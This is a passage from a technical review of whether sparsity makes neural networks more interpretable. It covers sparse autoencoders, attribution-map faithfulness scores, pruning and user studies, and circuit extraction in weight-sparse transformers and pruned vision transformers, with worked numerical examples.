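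They also tested whether adding a unit's direction to the language model's activations moved its text towards the explained concept. This worked in 6.3% of attempts without the penalty and 13.0% with it. But only 185 of the 300 surviving units received a valid explanation, compared with all 300 in the ordinary autoencoder. Counting every unexplained unit as a failure lowers the success rate with the penalty to 8.0%, which removes most of the advantage. So not all the surviving units were readable, even though the autoencoder had lost about 90% of its dictionary.

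### Extra penalties on a top-k autoencoder

Top-k selection leaves the activations it discards free to take any size, as long as they stay below the ones it keeps. *Beyond the Hard Budget* adds a penalty before the selection and tests two versions separately. The first charges only for the activations that top-k is about to discard. If a layer has activations of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 and keeps two, the charge is 0.5λ, and the two it keeps do not shrink. The second charges for the ratio

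Σ|aᵢ| / √(Σaᵢ²)

whose square is roughly the number of units doing the work. It is 1 for a single active unit and 4 for four equally active ones. In this example it is 3, so the penalty pushes the autoencoder to concentrate its activations on fewer units.

The main measure is a monosemanticity score, the average similarity between pairs of images, in which each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two activations. Suppose a unit has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two pictures of dogs and 0.2 on a picture of a lorry. The dogs have a similarity of 0.9, and the lorry has similarities of 0.1 and 0.2 with them. The score is

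(0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.16 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.16) = 0.67

If the lorry no longer activates the unit, the score rises to 0.9. Unlike the SoLU ratings, this measure includes weak activations, but gives them less weight than strong ones.

The table gives average scores on ImageNet with 32 active units. The autoencoders take as input the outputs of three existing image models: CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on images paired with text, and a vision transformer trained on images with class labels.

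| Image model | Top-k only | Charge on discarded activations | Charge on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 |
| Vision transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 |

With either penalty, the autoencoders reconstructed the models' outputs at least about as accurately as without one. The gains ranged from none to substantial, and the first penalty did better on all three models. Changing k, the number of active units, can affect the score more than either penalty does. For the vision transformer without a penalty, the score was only 0.155 with 128 active units, less than half the score with 32.

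The score is based on image similarity as computed by the image model, so groupings that make no sense to people could score well. A second measure, based on class labels, supports the result. For the vision transformer, the share of a unit's activating images that belonged to the most common class among them rose from an average of 24% to 38% with the first penalty.

### A readable dictionary for an unchanged network

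None of these gains made the image models themselves easier to interpret. Their weights stayed frozen while the autoencoders trained, so every channel responded to the same images before and after. The vision transformer's scores of 0.346 and 0.474 are for two different dictionaries of the same network.

The rotation example shows how a dictionary can be interpretable when the network's channels are not. Suppose a network's two channels have activations of (0.71, 0.71) when an image contains a dog and (−0.71, 0.71) when it contains a leash. An autoencoder that learns these two directions has one unit for dogs and one for leashes, but each of the network's channels still responds to both objects. The dictionary may help a person understand the network, but penalising the dictionary's units does not change how the network represents dogs and leashes.

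A dictionary can also omit information. In the case with the largest gain in the table, the autoencoder accounted for 78% of the variance in the network's output, and no unit in the dictionary represented any information in the other 22%.

Accurate reconstructions also don't guarantee that the dictionary's units match the network's. Korznikov and colleagues could check this because each output of their sparse layer is a sum of contributions from eight known neurons. They trained an autoencoder on those outputs with the correct number of units and the correct k. Its reconstruction error was only about 4%, but the cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest dictionary direction averaged 0.47. An exact match would score 1, and random directions would score about 0.24.

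A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, scored 0.71 on the same test. It has to imitate the layer's computation, not just compress the layer's output, which may explain why it came closer to the network's own neurons.

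## Attribution maps and user studies of sparse networks

Sparsity might make a network's individual decisions easier to explain even if it doesn't make the channels easier to name. Researchers have looked for this effect in attribution maps, which mark the pixels that seem to drive a decision, and in user studies. Most of them removed individual weights, so their results concern weight sparsity rather than channel sparsity, but one group tested Network Slimming.

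### How a map is made

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make a map by hiding random parts of an image. They record the probability the network gives to a class under each random mask. A pixel's importance is the average probability over the masks that leave it visible:

S(pixel) = (1/(N · p)) Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(pixel)

Here N is the number of masks, p is the chance that a mask shows a given pixel, and f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) is the class probability for the image under mask i. Suppose one mask shows only a dog's ear, a second shows the ear and some grass, a third shows only the grass, and a fourth shows neither. If the probabilities of "dog" are 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the ear scores 0.8 and the grass 0.4.

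Grad-CAM, the method that most studies of pruning use, needs access to the network's channels. It takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last convolutional layer and gives each channel a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over that channel's positions:

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Pruning can change an attribution map without changing the network's predictions. Some attribution methods multiply each channel's activations by a weight, add the results, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the map to the size of the image. Suppose channel 1 has activations of 3 on a dog and 0.6 on the grass, with a weight of 0.5. Channel 2 is a closed channel that outputs 2 everywhere, with a weight of −0.2. The map is 1.1 on the dog and 0 on the grass. Deleting channel 2 and folding its constant output into the next layer leaves the predictions unchanged, but the map becomes 1.5 on the dog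 and 0.3 on the grass.

### Scoring a map by deleting or inserting pixels

An attribution map is faithful if the pixels it marks as important affect the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues test this by replacing pixels with a constant value, most important first, and plotting the probability of the predicted class. The deletion score is the area under this curve, and lower is better because a faithful map makes the probability drop early. For the insertion score, they start from a blurred image and restore the most important pixels first, so a larger area is better. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) notes that sharper maps tend to do well on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion.

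These scores were designed to compare attribution maps from a single network. Comparing a pruned network with the original is harder because the two may differ in confidence. In the table, two networks produce the same map for the same image, but the second is always half as confident as the first.

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Average ÷ starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
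| Confident network | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.375 |
| Less confident network | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.375 |

The less confident network gets a deletion score twice as good, though its map is no better. Dividing each network's score by its starting probability removes the difference. Some researchers instead measure the average drop in probability, where higher is better. This favours the more confident network, which scores 0.63 against 0.31.

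Even after dividing by the starting value, the average drop can differ between models whose attributions are equally good. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) compares two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. One has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1, and for both the weights themselves are a perfect attribution. Yet the average drop is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. A pruned network that uses fewer parts of an image could likewise score higher without having better attributions.

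They correct for this by finding the best and worst scores that any order of deletion could give for that model and input, and reporting where the actual score falls between them. Both linear models then score 1. For language models trained to classify text, the best possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same dataset. They also found eleven published studies that had compared models without this correction.

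### Faithfulness after pruning

The closest evidence on gate penalties comes from Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*. They applied Network Slimming, at 50% to 90% sparsity, to a network that labels every pixel of a street scene and estimates its distance from the camera. They scored the Grad-CAM maps by deleting regions of the image in order of importance. For the labelling task, they divided each output by the original output to correct for confidence.

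Pruning did not clearly improve faithfulness. On the labelling task, faithfulness stayed largely stable until around 90% sparsity, where it fell along with the network's performance. On the distance task, it held until about 75% sparsity. A second method, which removes whole filters, gave broadly similar results on indoor scenes. These results agree with Frankle and Bau, who used network dissection and found that interpretability holds until accuracy declines.

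Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, report a more favourable result for weight sparsity. They trained ResNet-18 on Imagenette, which contains ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They then pruned the network in rounds, each time removing the smallest weights, resetting the others to their initial values and retraining.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Change from the full network |
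|---|---|---|
| none | 84.15% | – |
| 10% | 83.08% | −1.07 points |
| 20% | 84.31% | +0.16 points |
| 30% | 85.58% | +1.43 points |
| 50% | 84.99% | +0.84 points |
| 70% | 83.99% | −0.16 points |

The researchers made attribution maps in two ways. Plain gradients measure how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Integrated gradients add up such responses along a path from a blank image to the real one. The researchers measured how concentrated each map was with the Gini index, which is 0 when all pixels matter equally and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all the importance. Pruning made both kinds of map more concentrated. For plain gradients, the index peaked when about 10% of the weights were removed, and for integrated gradients, it peaked at about 20%.

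Suwal and colleagues conclude that light to moderate pruning makes maps more faithful, but their scores support this only for plain gradients, which scored best at 20% pruning. Integrated gradients hardly improved up to 20% and scored best at 50–70%, where the maps looked noisier. The score was the average drop as important pixels were removed, so Edin and colleagues' objection applies. The pruned networks may have relied on fewer pixels without the maps describing the networks any better.

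### Concepts that merge

Suwal and colleagues also looked for the concepts the network uses to recognize the class "parachute". They used CRAFT, which cuts images into patches and splits the network's activations on them into a set number of recurring patterns, here ten. It then ranks the patterns by how much changing each one alters the network's output.

In the full network, the top concept was a brightly coloured canopy against a blue sky, with an importance of 0.495. After light pruning, the leading concepts were still canopies, seen from further away or close up. From 30% pruning onwards, parachutes increasingly shared a concept with water, folds of fabric or unrelated textures. At 70%, the top concept still contained parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant, including text and parts of buildings.

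This mixing is expected under the superposition argument when a network has to pack its features more tightly, and it happened with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers examined only one class and judged the concepts by eye. CRAFT also computes a new set of ten patterns for each network, so some of the mixing may come from how CRAFT divides the activations.

### Maps that match the object

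Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, compared attribution maps with human-drawn outlines of objects. They pruned two convolutional networks (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) and two image transformers (ViT-B/32 and Swin V2), removing 20% of the remaining weights at a time until almost none were left. The first score is the share of a map's total importance that lies inside the outline. The second is the share of the map's N most important pixels that lie inside the outline, where N is the number of pixels in the object. If an object covers 100 pixels and 70 of the map's top 100 pixels fall on it, the second score is 0.7.

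They also tested object discovery, in which a program uses the network's features to find objects without labels. The table shows the share of weights removed where they report a "sweet spot", which for attribution means that accuracy and map scores both improved.

| Network | Attribution | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15% | 85% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | roughly steady |
| ViT-B/32 | none | 40%, 60% and 90% |
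| Swin V2 | 50%, on some measures | not reported |

The sweet spots vary too much between networks and tasks to give much guidance on how far to prune. When pruned beyond them, the convolutional networks' map scores held steady or rose as accuracy fell, while the transformers' scores mostly fell with accuracy. A higher score does not necessarily mean a more faithful map. As Petsiuk and colleagues point out, a network may recognise a car partly by the road, and a faithful map should then mark the road. A score based on the car's outline would penalise the map for doing so.

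Cassano and colleagues tested alignment with human perception by measuring accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images that people still recognise easily, such as silhouettes and pictures with false colours. Accuracy generally fell with pruning, more so in ResNet-50 and Swin than in the two smaller networks. ResNet-18 improved on silhouettes at five pruning steps and on two sets of colour images at one step each. With four networks, 17 datasets and more than a dozen pruning levels, a few such improvements would be likely even if pruning never helped.

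### Asking people about the maps

In *Less Is More*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They pruned the convolutional weights of a VGG-16 network trained on Imagenette, retrained it, and made Grad-CAM maps for 500 images. They collected 37,500 answers across three experiments.

In the pre-study, participants saw an image between two heat maps, one from the full network and one from a pruned network, without knowing which was which. They chose the network whose decision seemed more reasonable. Excluding ties, participants chose the pruned network over the full one in 53.4% of answers when it kept half its weights, and in 47.1% when it kept 1/32 of them.

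A larger experiment repeated the comparison on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and the preference almost vanished. The average advantage over the full network was 0.013 with half the weights left, 0.010 with a quarter and 0.027 with an eighth. Each average comes from 2,500 answers and has a standard error of about 0.02, so all three could be due to chance. Participants also barely agreed with each other, with a score of 0.086 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

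The task in the last experiment had correct answers. The researchers showed participants only the 10% of pixels with the highest importance scores in the map, and participants had to name the object from a list of ten classes or say that they couldn't tell.

| Convolutional weights left | Correct | Wrong | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% |
| 1/2 | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% |
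| 1/4 | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% |
| 1/8 | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% |
| 1/32 | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% |

Merkle and colleagues consider it best to keep half the weights, but the gain there is only 14 correct answers out of 2,500, less than the difference of about 25 that chance alone would typically produce. The loss of 94 correct answers at a quarter of the weights is much less likely to be due to chance. Accuracy on dogs nevertheless rose from 90.0% for the full network to 97.2% with an eighth of the weights left, while accuracy on parachutes fell from 88.0% to 71.2% with a quarter left. The fall for parachutes is consistent with the merging that Suwal and colleagues saw in different networks.

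Networks also score higher on this test when they rely on the object itself. For one photograph of a person with a chainsaw, the full network's map showed mainly the person's pose and a tree, and only one of five participants named the chainsaw. The map from the network with a quarter of the weights showed the chainsaw, and all five named it. The full network's map may have been just as faithful, because that network may have relied on the background.

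### What retraining could explain

The gains from light pruning are small, and most could instead come from extra training. Cassano and colleagues repeat the whole training schedule after every round of pruning, so even their most lightly pruned network has trained for about twice as long as the unpruned one. Merkle and colleagues also retrain after pruning. Neither group reports results for an unpruned network given the same extra training, a control that some work on circuits includes.

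Suwal and colleagues restart from the initial weights each time, so extra training is less likely to explain their results. But their accuracies vary by up to 2.5 points with no clear trend, and retraining could also change the maps. None of these studies establishes that light pruning makes the network itself clearer. The evidence that heavy pruning makes maps less useful to people is stronger, since extra training should, if anything, have helped the pruned networks.

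### Making only the final layer sparse

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, avoid this problem by leaving the rest of the network alone. A classifier's last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the channels before it, which they call deep features. In ResNet-50 there are 2,048 of these, and an ordinary final layer uses all of them for every class. Wong and colleagues keep the features fixed and fit a new final layer with the elastic net penalty

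λ[½(1 − α)‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁]

where β holds the layer's weights and α sets the balance between a squared penalty and an L1 penalty. The L1 part makes the layer sparse, but the squared part favours keeping near-duplicates, as it does with gates, so the explanation may still contain some. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet when each layer uses all its features, only the ten with the largest weights for each class, or only the others.

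| Final layer | All features | Top ten | All but the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 74.03% | 58.46% | 55.22% |
| Sparse | 72.24% | 69.78% | 10.84% |

Ten features are almost enough to match the sparse layer's accuracy, while the dense layer's ten largest weights leave out much of what that layer uses.

To find out whether people benefit, Wong and colleagues set 2,000 tasks on Mechanical Turk, half for the sparse layer and half for the dense one, with five participants per task. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images, because pictures of its features are easier to read. The network was 57.65% accurate with the sparse layer, which used 39 features per class on average, and 61.23% accurate with the dense layer. Participants saw pictures of five features that the layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights. They then chose which of three photographs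 they thought the network would rate as most likely to belong to that class.

The participants' combined vote was right in 63.0% of tasks with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Participants did better with the sparse layer even when the correct photograph showed an object from another class (57.3% against 30.6%), so they were predicting the network's behaviour and not just recognising the object.

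This gain is much larger than any in the pruning studies, but it comes from shortening the explanation. Both layers take the same channels as input, and each channel still responds to the same images. Five features are a substantial part of a sum with 39 terms but usually a small part of one with hundreds. The sparse layer may also select features that are easier to recognise, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of length.

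A shorter explanation can still reveal something about the original network. Wong and colleagues fitted a sparse layer to a language model that developers had trained to detect toxic comments without relying on words for religions, nationalities and other identities. The few features left showed that the model treated such words as evidence that a comment was harmless, a bias that had been hard to see in the original dense layer. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's prediction to non-toxic 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the original model.

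## Circuits extracted from sparse and dense models

Wong and colleagues shortened an explanation by making a network's last layer sparse. Circuit extraction applies the same idea to a whole model, searching for the few nodes needed for one task. To analyze a trained model this way, researchers add gates to it and apply the sparsity penalty to those gates, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

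### How a penalty finds a circuit

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, put a gate on every node of a trained language model. A node is an MLP neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the vector running through the model. Only the gates train, and they minimise

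task loss + λ × (number of open gates)

The second term is an L0 penalty, and each gate is fully open or fully closed, as in Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's attention-head experiments. A closed gate replaces its node's activation at every position of every prompt with the node's average activation over the pretraining text.

After training the gates, the researchers adjust how many are open until the task loss is 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nodes with open gates form the circuit, and each nonzero weight between two of them counts as one edge. The researchers also tried hard-concrete gates for this search, but these did not outperform their own method.

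### Transformers with few weights

Gao and colleagues used this method to compare ordinary language models with models they trained with sparse weights. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also made the activations mildly sparse, using a top-k rule to keep only a quarter of them at each node location.

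The researchers trained all the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted ordinary code about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the model needs those nodes.

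### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model has to close a string in a program with a quotation mark that matches the opening one. Four components perform most of the computation.

| Component | Where it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | first MLP | is positive at an opening mark of either type |
| Type classifier | first MLP | is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one |
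| Key channel | a later attention head | reads the detector, so the head attends to the opening mark |
| Value channel | the same head | reads the classifier, so the head copies the type to the end |

Suppose the string has five tokens (the word fragments or symbols that the model reads) and the detector is 1 at the opening mark and 0 at the other four. The query at the last token, which determines what the head attends to, is a positive constant, say 5. The head then gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of its attention. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs about +0.97 or −0.97, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

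The four components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. Some of its nodes, but not all, have a single meaning throughout the pretraining text.

A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but among 80 tokens they give only 0.025. In a long nested list, the average can therefore fall below the threshold, and the model should write one closing bracket instead of two. The researchers confirmed this error in the unpruned model, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is stronger evidence for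 the explanation than a low task loss, because the error was not used to find the circuit.

These are favourable examples. The researchers chose three tasks to study by hand because their circuits looked simple, and they spent about a day on each. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without task data. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

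### Capability, scale and cost

Making the weights sparser shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. One reason may be that each neuron has fewer connections. For example, 1 million nonzero weights average 100 per neuron in a model with 10,000 neurons, and 50 per neuron in a model with 20,000.

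More sparsity does not improve every measure. Gao and colleagues tested whether each node in a circuit could work with only two activation values, which would make the node easier to describe as on or off. This generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights. Longer training improved prediction but usually enlarged the circuits.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, partly because graphics cards handle scattered weights inefficiently. The researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they do not expect the approach to reach the most capable models.

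They therefore tried training a sparse model as a companion to an existing dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from "double" to "single" and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model, which became much more likely to output a single quote mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and cover only two hand-picked channels.

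### Circuits that the model does not use

A small circuit that solves a task may still work differently from the full model. Earlier experiments showed that a well-chosen mask can make even a network with random weights do well on image tasks. In 2026, a researcher repeated the work on sparse transformers and looked for the same problem in models trained on short English stories.

The replication mostly reproduced the main result. On two of three tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, so the advantage of sparse training does not come only from counting weights. It also set closed nodes to zero instead of their average, because this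 usually gave smaller circuits.

The researcher then made up a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but there was no reason for the model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the gates must have assembled it from parts that normally do something else.

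Individual nodes also changed their roles. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned model. After pruning, an attention head that had picked out the name attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that were nearly inactive on other words.

The clearest failure came from a task with two names, where the final pronoun had to match the first name. The training prompts always paired a man's name with a woman's, so two rules fit them equally well.

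| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Tom fell, Anna helped … | him | him | him |
| When Tom fell, Paul helped … | him | him | her |

The full model was right 89% of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender, so it could not have relied on the second rule. The researcher ran the gate training 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right answer a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts. Someone who read such a circuit would conclude that the model follows a rule it does not follow.

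### How normalisation helps a small circuit

One cause is the normalisation at the end of the model, which divides the activation vector by its length. Suppose the full model's vector has a component of 3 in the direction that favours the right answer and a combined length of 10 in all other directions. Dividing by the total length, 10.4, reduces the useful component to 0.29. A circuit might keep only a tenth of the useful component, 0.3, and reduce the length in the other directions to 0.4. The total length is then 0.5, so the useful component becomes 0.6 after division. The circuit therefore appears to favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does, even though it lost most of the useful signal before normalisation.

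The remedy is to keep dividing by the full model's length, which would leave the circuit in this example with a useful component of only 0.03. When the researcher froze the normalisation this way, circuits became much larger at the same loss. Circuits from the larger story model also handled same-gender prompts better, but those from the smaller model handled them worse, so freezing the normalisation is only a partial solution.

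A second cause is that the search tests only one combination of closed gates. In the table's example, three nodes contribute to the score of the right answer on some input, and each contributes zero when ablated.

| Nodes ablated | Contributions left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 4, −4 | 1 |
| the second and third | 1 | 1 |
| the second only | 1, −4 | −3 |
| the third only | 1, 4 | 5 |

Ablating the second and third nodes together leaves the score unchanged, so the penalty closes both gates and the circuit appears to need only the first node, even though each of the other two matters a great deal on its own. In reply to the replication, a researcher who works on decomposing model weights proposed ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary chooses to do the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working in every case. The adversary needs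 limits, such as using one subset for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

Gao and colleagues acknowledged that replacing nodes with their averages is an imperfect test. They argued that it was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, because pushing activations outside their normal range should harm performance much more often than it helps. This argument is reasonable for nodes chosen at random, but a search for the smallest circuit favors the unusual cases where replacing nodes helps performance.

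The criticism in the replication is limited to the extraction method and is not a claim that sparse training has failed. Setting nodes to zero may also have made the problem worse. Replacing them with their averages might have produced more faithful circuits, though the simple pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. It remains open whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a stricter search.

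### Explaining one weight at a time

Sparse training can be tested without extracted circuits by examining what each weight does in the complete model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) automate this for weights in MLP layers. They set one weight to zero, record where in a large text the model's predictions change most, and give those passages to a language model. The language model then writes short programs meant to predict where the weight matters, for instance by checking whether the current word is *import* or *from*.

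To score a program, they remove the weight and restore it only at the positions where the program predicts it matters, then, in a separate test, only at all the other positions. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0000 with the weight and 2.0040 without it. If restoring the weight at the predicted positions lowers the loss to 2.0004, the program recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.0036, those positions account for 10%. A weight counts as interpretable if the first figure is at least 75%, the second is at most 25%, and the program selects no more than half of all positions.

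The table gives the share of nonzero weights that pass. For the last column, a program must also pass reliably on ten more samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the program | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

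The middle two rows, from the replication described above, are the fairest comparison because those models have the same architecture and training text. The sparse model's rate is about twice the dense model's on one new sample and more than six times as high on ten. The ICML 2026 abstract of this work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which corresponds to the easier test.

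Part of the gap may reflect the size of each weight's effect on the loss. A dense model spreads its computation across far more weights, so removing one often changes the loss too little to measure reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size, but the dense models had very few weights with large effects.

The explanations are also narrow. They describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. Most are simple word lists, and the programs cannot express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". The nine incoming weights of one neuron that responds to numbers had separate descriptions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Even if these explanations are accepted, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the better sparse model have no reliable description of this kind.

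### Pruning a vision transformer

Training a sparse model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so pruning an ordinary model would be useful if it gave the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* tests this on DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by its input activation and removes the weights with the smallest results. The pruned models were then trained for two more passes through the data, either on the correct labels or to imitate the original model. When trained on labels, the model with 70% of its weights removed reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for the original. With 90% removed, accuracy was 61.5%.

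Pruning made the weights more modular. An algorithm divided the neurons of each MLP, together with its inputs and outputs, into 12 groups that were as weakly connected to one another as possible. It then added up the share of each group's connection strength that leaves the group. The modularity gap is the total for randomly shuffled weights minus this total. The gap was 0.27 in the original model, 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed and 1.03 with 90% removed. Most of the increase at 70% came from the pattern of removed weights, since the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffling kept that pattern and moved only the remaining values.

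The circuits did not become simpler. For each of 100 classes, gates selected the nodes needed to reproduce the model's decision on whether an image belongs to the class. The search included three safeguards:

- The gates trained to match the model's own answers, including its mistakes, because a circuit trained on the correct labels can follow rules that the model does not use.
- The normalisation layers could not divide by less than they do in the full model, which prevents the amplification described above.
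- For each class, all models' circuits had to reproduce their own model equally well, because a less accurate circuit can be smaller.

Simple agreement would be a poor measure for the last comparison. A model that almost never predicts "alligator" agrees 98% of the time with a circuit that always answers no. The paper uses Cohen's κ instead, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (agreement − chance)/(1 − chance)

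The average target was 0.69. If the model and the circuit each classify half the images as positive, they would agree on 50% of them by chance, and meeting this target requires them to agree on about 85%.

At equal fidelity, the original model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average. The four pruned models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. The increase is small, but all four 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. None of the alternative settings gave a clear decrease. Circuits for different classes shared at least as many of their nodes after pruning as before, so pruning had not separated the classes.

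Circuits in pruned models may need extra nodes because ablation breaks these models more easily. When a random 10% of nodes were set to their average values, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, while the 70%-pruned and 90%-pruned models trained on labels kept 50% and 2%. When ablated nodes instead took values from other images, the 70%-pruned model's circuits were still larger than the original's, but the 90%-pruned model's were no longer clearly larger. This second check covered only 20 classes, and both pruned models in it had been trained by imitation.

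The circuits seem to capture something real about the original model. In a separate test, *Sparse but Not Simpler* removes 70% of the weights without further training, then restores a few percent of them. Restoring weights in a class's own circuit reversed 93% of the total drop in the correct class's log-probability. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes reversed at most 42%. For the American alligator class, pruning reduced accuracy from 92% to 48%, and restoring weights in its circuit brought it back to 92%. Classes with larger circuits also tended to lose more accuracy at 90% pruning.

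### What finetuning does without pruning

The study of attribution maps in the previous section lacked a control for extra training. *Sparse but Not Simpler* includes one by finetuning the original model in the same way without removing any weights. Finetuning alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning 70% of the weights added another 0.58. The control also affects how to interpret the other measures, shown here for models finetuned on labels. In every row, a higher value means better interpretability.

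| Measure | Original | Finetuned only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| How well neurons separate a class | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| How well autoencoder features separate a class | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Attribution map's advantage over random order | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

In the second and third rows, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The neurons are the 50 in the last block that matter most for each class. The 70%-pruned model's neurons seem less clear than the original model's, but they are slightly clearer than the finetuned control's. This small gain did not generalise to DeiT-B, a related model, where pruning made the neurons less clear than the control's.

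The result for sparse-autoencoder features is less certain. Between 68% and 86% of the autoencoders' units were dead, and the autoencoders reconstructed the pruned models' activations less accurately. The lower score may therefore be partly due to worse autoencoders.

The deletion scores in the last row can be misleading without a random baseline. A lower score normally means a better map. Deleting pixels in the order given by the map produced a score of about 0.21 for the original model and 0.08 for the 90%-pruned one, while deleting them in random order gave 0.39 and 0.09. The pruned model lost confidence whichever pixels were deleted, and its maps were hardly better than chance.

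### Why sparse training and pruning can give different results

Part of the apparent disagreement between the results on language and vision models arises because one study counts edges and the other counts nodes. Suppose a circuit has ten nodes in one layer and ten in the next. With all the weights present, it has 100 edges. Removing 90% of the weights at random leaves about 10 edges, but the circuit still has 20 nodes. Similarly, circuits in the pruned vision models had about a third as many weights as the original model's at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%, but they held a slightly larger share of the weights that remained.

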